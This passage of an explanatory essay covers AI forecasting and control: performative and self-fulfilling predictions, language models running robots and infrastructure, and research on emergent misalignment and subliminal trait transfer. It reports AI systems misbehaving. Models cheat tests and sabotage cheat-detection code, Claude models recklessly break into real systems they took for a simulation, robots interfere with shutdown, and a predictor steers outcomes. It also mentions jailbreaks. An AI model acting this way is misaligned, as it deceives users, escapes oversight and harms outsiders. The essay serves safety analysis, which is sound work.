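Blurring and missing examples both make a forecast of a record storm too weak, so the two failures can look identical. Missing examples cause an ordinary error, which more data on violent storms would help reduce. Blurring remains even after perfect training, because 20 and 20 is the best-scoring answer when nobody can know which town the storm will hit. The model competently does what the score rewards, which isn't what its designers wanted. That makes blurring a mild case of misalignment, even though the model takes no action and doesn't model people.

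Wessel and colleagues would object to calling the averaged forecast a defect in the model, since it is correct for someone who needs the average wind. The misalignment was between the score and the forecast's use, and engineers fixed it by changing the score. They could do so quickly because they could work out mathematically what the old score rewarded.

AI weather models can also fail on climate questions because they learn that tomorrow will usually resemble today, as Gavin Schmidt (2026) explains in *AI and climate modeling update*. If researchers suddenly make the ocean warmer in the input, a physics-based model warms up, but an AI model may continue much as before. This is the same kind of shortcut as a controller learning to pump at six o'clock. It is still an error, because the models lose their skill when the shortcut fails, and some no longer even conserve energy. One remedy under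 discussion is to train them on simulations with almost random ocean temperatures, so that they can't rely on each day resembling the last.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Publishing a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but publishing a forecast of fuel supply can change how drivers buy fuel, and the forecast can come true as a result. If a trusted system predicts a shortage, drivers may fill their tanks immediately and empty the petrol stations. If it predicts no shortage, they buy as usual and the stations have enough fuel.

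Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality, and focuses on cases where it changes the thing predicted. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a doctor acts on a model's prediction of an illness and prevents it. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the mathematical framework in 2020. Its central idea is a map from each possible model to the data the world would produce if people used it. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as the same whichever model is in use.

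Some invented numbers show why this matters for fuel.

| Published chance of a shortage | Chance that a shortage then happens |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% |

Forecasts of 5, 50 and 95 per cent would all be calibrated, because the event would happen exactly as often as each one predicts. The Brier score, where lower is better, rules out 50 per cent, which averages 0.25. But 5 and 95 per cent both average 0.0475, so scoring for accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast that leaves the town with fuel to the one that leaves it without. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that calibrated predictions of this kind always exist and that an algorithm can find them efficiently, but warns that they are not always desirable.

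In Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a company is building a machine to predict everything, and the person in charge thinks of it as an impartial observer. An intern objects that share prices will rise if the machine predicts a rise and fall if it predicts a fall. Since several different predictions could be correct, something has to determine which one the machine gives. The two obvious options are to leave it to chance or to give the machine human values so that it can pick the best future, and both are uncomfortable for people who wanted a neutral forecaster.

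Self-fulfilling forecasts also undermine the argument that errors soon become visible. If a forecast of a petrol shortage prompts drivers to empty the stations, the forecast turns out to be correct. King and Mertens argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that some true predictions deserve blame, even though a record of accuracy seems to count in the forecaster's favour. People can discover the damage only by asking what would have happened under a different forecast, which no instrument measures.

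*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes as far as saying that the problem arises whenever a prediction concerns people. That includes many infrastructure forecasts, such as those of demand for water, power and road space. The size of the effect depends on who sees the forecast. A forecast of tonight's water demand can't change when people shower if only a pump scheduler receives it, but people may fill their bathtubs if a newspaper prints that the taps may run dry.

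### Landing on a shortage and being rewarded for one

A predictor can end up forecasting shortages even if nothing in its training favours them. Suppose engineers retrain the fuel model every month on what happened after its previous forecasts. If the first version forecasts a 70 per cent chance of a shortage, shortages follow 85 per cent of the time, so the next version forecasts 85, and the forecasts climb towards 95. If the first version forecasts 30 per cent, later forecasts fall towards 5. Training favours neither result, because each round moves the forecast towards past outcomes, which the forecast can't change.

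This can do great harm, but it isn't steering, because a predictor that reaches the worse forecast this way does not tend to return to that forecast if engineers restart it at 30 per cent.

Training can also reward a model for influencing people. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that when predictions have effects, a model can predict well either by learning existing patterns or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Suppose a forecast of 99 per cent causes panic so reliably that it comes true 99 per cent of the time. Its average Brier score is about 0.01, almost five times better than the score for the harmless forecast of 5 per cent. If a model learns by trial and error from its published forecasts, and its score includes their effects, training will favour the alarming forecast whatever it forecasts at first, as long as it tries the alarming one often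 enough.

*Predictors as Agents* describes how a system trained only to predict could learn to influence what it predicts. The system receives video from an AI laboratory and learns to forecast the next frames, with later frames counting for less in its score. Researchers there use its predictions to make decisions, so today's prediction affects what the camera records next month. Training then favours predictions partly for making the laboratory easier to predict later, even if nobody intended to reward that.

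Developers could accidentally create the same incentive when selecting models. Suppose they train ten fuel models on old records, publish each one's forecasts in a different region, and keep the model with the best record. Even though the training didn't reward influence, this selection favors the model whose forecasts most reliably cause panic. Developers could avoid this by comparing the models on outcomes from before anyone published their forecasts. The consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI follows the same principle.

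None of this requires much of a model of people. The fuel predictor only has to learn that shortages follow alarming forecasts, which it could do without any information about fear or queues. It doesn't need a detailed model of itself either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a rough, outside description of itself could be enough. A system that had learned that a certain forecasting service is usually right could start predicting whatever that service was likely to announce, without containing any description of its own workings. Better knowledge of people would make steering more effective, though, because a predictor could work out in advance which announcement would cause a panic.

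### Whether a predictor can avoid planning

A predictor might also contain a planning process that nobody designed. Hubinger considers this in his discussion of microscope AI, a proposal he credits to Chris Olah. Developers would train a predictive model and use transparency tools to check that it performs no optimisation, meaning no internal search for ways to achieve an objective. People would then study what the model had learned and make the decisions themselves.

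Sun and colleagues did a modest study of this kind in their work on the Dubai storm. They traced which parts of the input affected GraphCast's rain forecast for the city over the next six hours. The influence was mainly local but extended from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, further than weather could travel in that time. This gave them some insight into how GraphCast had learned, but certifying that a network contains no search would take much stronger evidence.

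Hubinger doubts that a "pure world model" is a clear idea. Someone could ask such a model how likely it is that a given action is the best way to achieve some aim, or what a certain agent should do next. To answer accurately, the model would have to run some kind of optimisation, at least implicitly. Developers would have to forbid such questions, find a way to estimate the answers without optimising, or show that the optimisation is safe.

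Whether a forecasting model has to work out good actions depends on what it predicts. Nothing in the atmosphere makes plans, so a model can forecast the next 12 hours of wind and pressure without working out anyone's best move. But a power grid's generators, traders and automatic controllers all choose actions to achieve something, and an accurate forecast of tomorrow's grid has to reproduce their choices. The controllers would still make such choices if no people were involved. Calculating what a controller will do puts a search for good actions inside a system that was supposed only to predict, although this is not the same as sharing the controller's goal.

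Hubinger also raises a more speculative worry, based on an argument by Paul Christiano about the universal prior, an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some of those programs might contain intelligent agents that predict correctly until they are trusted, then give a false answer that serves their own ends, in which case perfect prediction could lead to deception. But no computer can run the universal prior, and Hubinger says that practical approximations might be completely fine, so the argument is a poor reason to distrust a present-day weather model.

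If a model began to optimise, and perhaps to deceive, before the transparency tools could detect it, the check would fail. Microscope AI would also be too slow for much of the work machines do. People can study a model before deciding where to build a reservoir, but not every time a controller sets a valve.

### When a controller acts on the forecast

Many forecasts already influence how machines are run. Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather* describes a system that produces 64 possible forecasts every hour. Engadget's *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts* reports that DeepMind expects the system to be useful to wind and solar companies, partly because it forecasts wind at about turbine height.

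Suppose each of the two towns that the storm might hit has a wind farm. A typical turbine runs at full power in a wind of 20 metres per second but shuts down above about 25 to protect itself. A grid controller using the blurred forecast of 20 at both farms would predict full power from both. But the storm hits only one farm, which shuts down, and the other has calm air, so the grid gets no wind power. A collection of realistic forecasts solves this only if the controller calculates the power for each forecast before averaging. Averaging the winds first would reproduce the blurred forecast, which describes a storm that cannot happen.

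A controller can also make a predictor's forecasts performative, meaning that they affect the outcomes they predict, even when no people are involved. Suppose a predictor warns when a data centre is about to overheat, and a controller responds to every warning by turning up the cooling. The servers stay cool, so the warnings look like false alarms in the records. If engineers retrain the predictor on those records, the new version will predict no overheating under the same conditions. The controller will then get no warning to turn up the cooling, and the servers will overheat.

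Engineers can avoid this by making the predictor forecast the result of each possible action, such as 27 degrees with extra cooling and 41 without it. They then have to record which action the controller took. If the controller always adds cooling in hot conditions, the records don't show what happens without it, so the forecast without extra cooling has to come from a simulator or cautious trials.

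The distinction between predictor and controller disappears if engineers train the two together to lower the electricity bill. Training then rewards accuracy only when it lowers the bill. A forecast that is 3 degrees too low may score better in training than a correct one, because the controller responds by cooling less. The output still looks like a temperature but works as an instruction to the cooling system, so an operator who relies on it to protect the servers will be using the wrong number.

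## Language models in charge of robots and infrastructure

The case for AI without human models depends on developers being able to keep information about people out of the training. Engineers did this for the tokamak, the cooling systems and the simulated water networks by using controllers that learned almost entirely from measurements and rewards. But many newer robots run on models that were first trained on huge amounts of human writing, so even a robot that sorts metal brackets may contain a lot of information about people.

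These robots are still the exception. Most robots follow a fixed program or a remote human operator and do narrow, repetitive work (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

### Turning a language model into a robot controller

In 2023, Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind described RT-2, an example of a vision-language-action model. They built it from a network that had learned from web pages and captioned images to answer questions about pictures. Such a network writes its answers as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text.

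The researchers then represented robot movements as tokens, just as text is represented. Each movement consisted of a few quantities, such as how far the hand should go forward. They divided each quantity's range into 256 steps and gave every step its own token. If a hand can move up to 5 centimetres forward or back, each step covers about 0.4 millimetres, and the token for step 140 means roughly half a centimetre forward.

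Finally, they trained the network on recordings of robots doing tasks, mixed with some of the original web data so that it would keep what it had already learned. The network then took a camera image and an instruction and wrote movements, which software converted into motor commands. Many later models, including π0.5, have a separate part that produces smooth movements directly, but they still start from a network trained on text and images.

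Developers train robot models on web data because robot recordings take a lot of work to collect. To teach a robot a skill, somebody typically operates it by remote control hundreds of times, according to an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Web data provides knowledge that those recordings lack. When someone asked RT-2 for a drink that would suit a tired person, it chose an energy drink, although it had learned nothing about tiredness from robot recordings.

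A factory robot built this way gets the same knowledge whether or not its job requires it, but it may not use that knowledge. Two of the robot policies that kept fetching the usual object instead of the requested one had the requested object's name encoded in their internal activity.

### Brackets, pianos and laundry

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model on 10 November. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the model's trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers, with a success rate of 96 per cent. Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

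The trial was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose the number or length of the attempts, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the figure applies to each bracket, a robot that handles 500 in a shift would get about 20 wrong.

Sorting brackets doesn't require a model of people, but the first Gemini Robotics was a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model, according to The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many humanoids use one model to plan and another to turn the plan into low-level commands. The planning model also has to understand instructions.

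General-purpose language models can now control a robot without first being specialised for robotics. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each language model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms, with details such as the lighting and layout changed.

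OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk a robot to a goal without disturbing a package. The models did badly at household chores. Across 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

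The pattern makes sense because these systems learned from text. They can easily work out a melody or a sum, but text contains little about how a wet plate slips or a shirt folds.

Anthropic had earlier found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. In that arrangement, a language model, which is a model of people, directs a controller that has no model of people. By late November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second on its index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, but the two language models it credits with the recent progress, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, also came first and second in Artificial Analysis's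 test.

Speed and reliability still limit language models that control robots. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that the models pause to reason between commands and may be less dependable than established robot software, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. It also says they may soon be able to use any internet-connected device, which would include many pumps and valves.

Language also creates a way to misuse machines. A robot that takes spoken instructions may accept a dangerous request disguised as a routine one, whereas a pump controller whose only inputs are readings can't be persuaded to flood a street. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google released a set of such disguised requests alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. Google separately reported that its general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of jailbreaks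 (attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safety limits), compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robot-planning model. EconoTimes notes that Google did not identify the 99.5 per cent as a score on the released requests. Neither figure is for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the robot's hands in the factory.

### What runs the grid and the waterworks

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks in the United States. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities started connecting their systems to the internet, which created security problems they still struggle with. A failed AI model at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, but a failed control system at a utility might leave people without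 power or water.

"AI" in accounts like this covers very different systems. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes uses such as balancing electrical load, detecting anomalies on the grid and coordinating traffic. Narrow systems trained on sensor data can do all of these, and they represent people only as patterns of demand. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* lists similar uses and a recent one, teams of AI agents that help operators make decisions. Such agents usually run on language models.

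For now, a language model in a control room is more likely to advise an operator than to move a valve. This makes the operator part of the safety system, so persuasive but wrong advice is a problem here too. If the operator always approves the model's recommendations, the model is in practice the controller. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene.

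In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose matching the amount of human oversight to how complex and risky the task is and how severe a failure would be. They worry particularly about cascading failures, where one breakdown causes others and conditions soon differ from anything in the training data.

The EU's AI Act classifies these systems by their intended use. An AI system is high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Its provider must then manage risks, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. These rules apply whether the system is a small network trained on pressure readings or a language model trained on much of the internet.

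The Act's introductory text describes these safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. An alarm that detects a dangerously low tank fits this description well. The controller that normally fills the tank may not, although it could do more harm. But the Act's general definition also covers components whose failure would endanger people, so the controller may still count. The rules for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts.

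### Insecure code and hostile answers

A utility that buys a language model may want to train it further on technical work, such as maintenance records or control software. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on technical work can change more than its technical skills.

Researchers trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about people or AI. They then asked the model ordinary open-ended questions. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were clearly misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The misaligned answers included harmful advice and recommendations that AI should enslave humanity.

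Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the assistant wasn't deceiving anyone. The model therefore seems to have carried over to other subjects the character of an assistant that would secretly give a user dangerous code, rather than the habit of writing such code.

The rate was considerably lower than 20 per cent on a broader set of questions and in most of the other models tested. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) later trained much smaller models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect even with mechanical subjects such as car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars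 suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity and found a pattern that became stronger after the bad training. Adjusting this pattern could produce or suppress the misaligned answers. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. This suggests that the model had learned about such characters from human writing and that training on bad advice made it act more like one. Training on a few hundred good answers reversed most of the change.

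*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, has a closer connection to controllers. It describes a language model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test program report success without solving the problem. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned in other situations. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

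Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the misalignment from spreading. The model still cheated on the tasks, but its behaviour elsewhere was much less misaligned. A pump controller that learns to fool its gauge has no concept of cheating, so learning the trick doesn't affect how it treats people. A language model has learned from many human stories about dishonesty that resemble the same trick.

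### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Filtering the training data may not solve the problem. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up another model's preference from filtered data that never mentions it. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list, then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

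Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. When the teacher had been trained on insecure code, the researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

A model with only two adjustable weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its number output is the sum of the weights, and its liking for owls is the first weight alone:

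| | First weight (liking for owls) | Second weight | Sum (number output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Student after training on numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The student only has to raise its sum from 0 to 2. Both weights affect the sum equally, so ordinary training adjusts them equally, and the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls without any training on owls. The preference would not transfer if the student were a different model whose first weight affected something else.

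Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the student and teacher start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. In their experiments, transfer mostly failed when the student and teacher started from different models.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced most of it to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the transfer, and even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

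### Without any human text

Cloud and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence that traits can pass between models not trained on text. They trained a small image network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a second network, with the same starting weights, to copy only those extra outputs, using only images of random noise. The second network could recognise more than half of real handwritten digits.

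The same could therefore happen with pump controllers. If an engineer trains a new controller on the outputs of an old one, and both started as the same network, the new controller might inherit the old one's habit of pumping at six o'clock even if the habit never appears in those outputs. But it can inherit only what the old controller had, so it can't inherit an attitude towards people from a controller that had none.

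Emergent misalignment is much less likely in a model trained without human text. The insecure-code experiment depends on the difference between deceiving a user and helping a student, which a network trained only on water pressures cannot represent. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model trained on text but not yet as an assistant, which is further evidence that the text is the source. A controller trained without text might still generalise a bad habit widely, for example by exploiting a second gauge after learning to exploit the first. That would be dangerous for a town, but it would not make the controller hostile to anyone.

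No experiment of this kind answers the question for robots, whose models lie between these extremes. A vision-language-action model starts from human text and then learns from thousands of recordings of arms and grippers. If further training on faulty car advice can change how a chatbot treats people, training on careless robot recordings might do the same to a robot's planning model. Many factories may also adapt their robots' models from the same original model, which is the condition under which hidden traits transfer from one model to another.

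### Mistaking the real world for a test

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into outsiders' real computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

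A language model can wrongly conclude that a real valve is simulated, because its training included text about tests and many actual tests. A narrow controller cannot make this mistake because it has no concept of a simulation. The same readings lead it to the same action in the simulator and at the waterworks.

Being fairly sure that it is in a test would not justify a model acting recklessly. Suppose opening a valve earns 1 point in a test but does 100 points of damage if the valve is real. A model that is 95 per cent sure it is in a test should expect to lose about 4 points by opening the valve (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100). It should open the valve only if the chance that the valve is real is below about 1 in 100. A model controlling machinery is therefore nearly always safer assuming that the equipment is real.

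In tests of stop commands, language models running robots have sometimes interfered with the shutdown. A physical cut-out or a barrier rule that limits the pump works in all these cases because it does not depend on how the model interprets its situation.

### Limits nobody wrote down

Knowledge of people is also useful for controlling physical systems. The fusion controller strained its coils because it lacked an engineer's common sense, and a tank controller could shut off a town's water because it had no information about what the water was for. A language model's training text covers both engineering practice and how people use water.

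The advantage is clearest in homes. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* explains that a robot cooking dinner has to know what "spicy" means locally and that a visiting aunt can't eat gluten. Even cleaning a floor requires a concept such as "a spill", which Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* uses as an example of common sense. Whether coffee on the floor is a spill depends on what people want from floors, which sensors don't measure.

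Some experiments support the idea. In *TidyBot* (2023), Wu, Antonova and colleagues gave a language model a few examples of where a person keeps things, such as light shirts in a drawer and dark ones in a closet. The model inferred a general rule and predicted the right place for new objects 91 per cent of the time. A narrow controller would have needed an example for nearly every kind of object, or an engineer to write the rule.

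Other evidence suggests that models often don't use relevant knowledge unless prompted. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the rewards for training simulated robots, and its rewards worked better than those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. But that result measures skill at the stated task. In a follow-up with a real robot dog, *DrEureka* (2024), the researchers had to instruct the model explicitly to consider safety. Without that instruction, it wrote rewards for speed that worked well in simulation but failed on the real robot. GPT-4's training data surely covered the limits of motors, but its rewards didn't account for them until the prompt mentioned safety.

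Older household tests had similar results. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) gave dangerous chores to simulated robots run by language models, and even the most cautious system refused only about one in ten of the detailed requests. Those models are long out of date, and Google's newer figures for resisting jailbreaks are far better. Refusing a dangerous request is also easier than noticing a dangerous shortcut in a harmless one.

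More knowledge can also make the shortcuts easier to find. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection of cases that models trained on internet-scale data still exploit badly stated objectives, and that their wider abilities can make the problem worse. Knowledge of waterworks lets a model recognise a missing limit, but it would also help the model think of tricks with the gauge that a system learning by trial and error might never find.

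Engineers can draw on a language model's knowledge without letting it control the equipment. The building managers in the commercial cooling project could recognise a problem when they saw one but could not list every limit in advance. A language model could draft that list, propose unusual situations for the simulator and identify flaws in the reward before training starts. People would check its suggestions, and a narrow controller with no language training would then run the pumps. If the suggestions were incomplete or deliberately misleading, the engineers could look for the problem in a written list rather than in a stream of valve settings.
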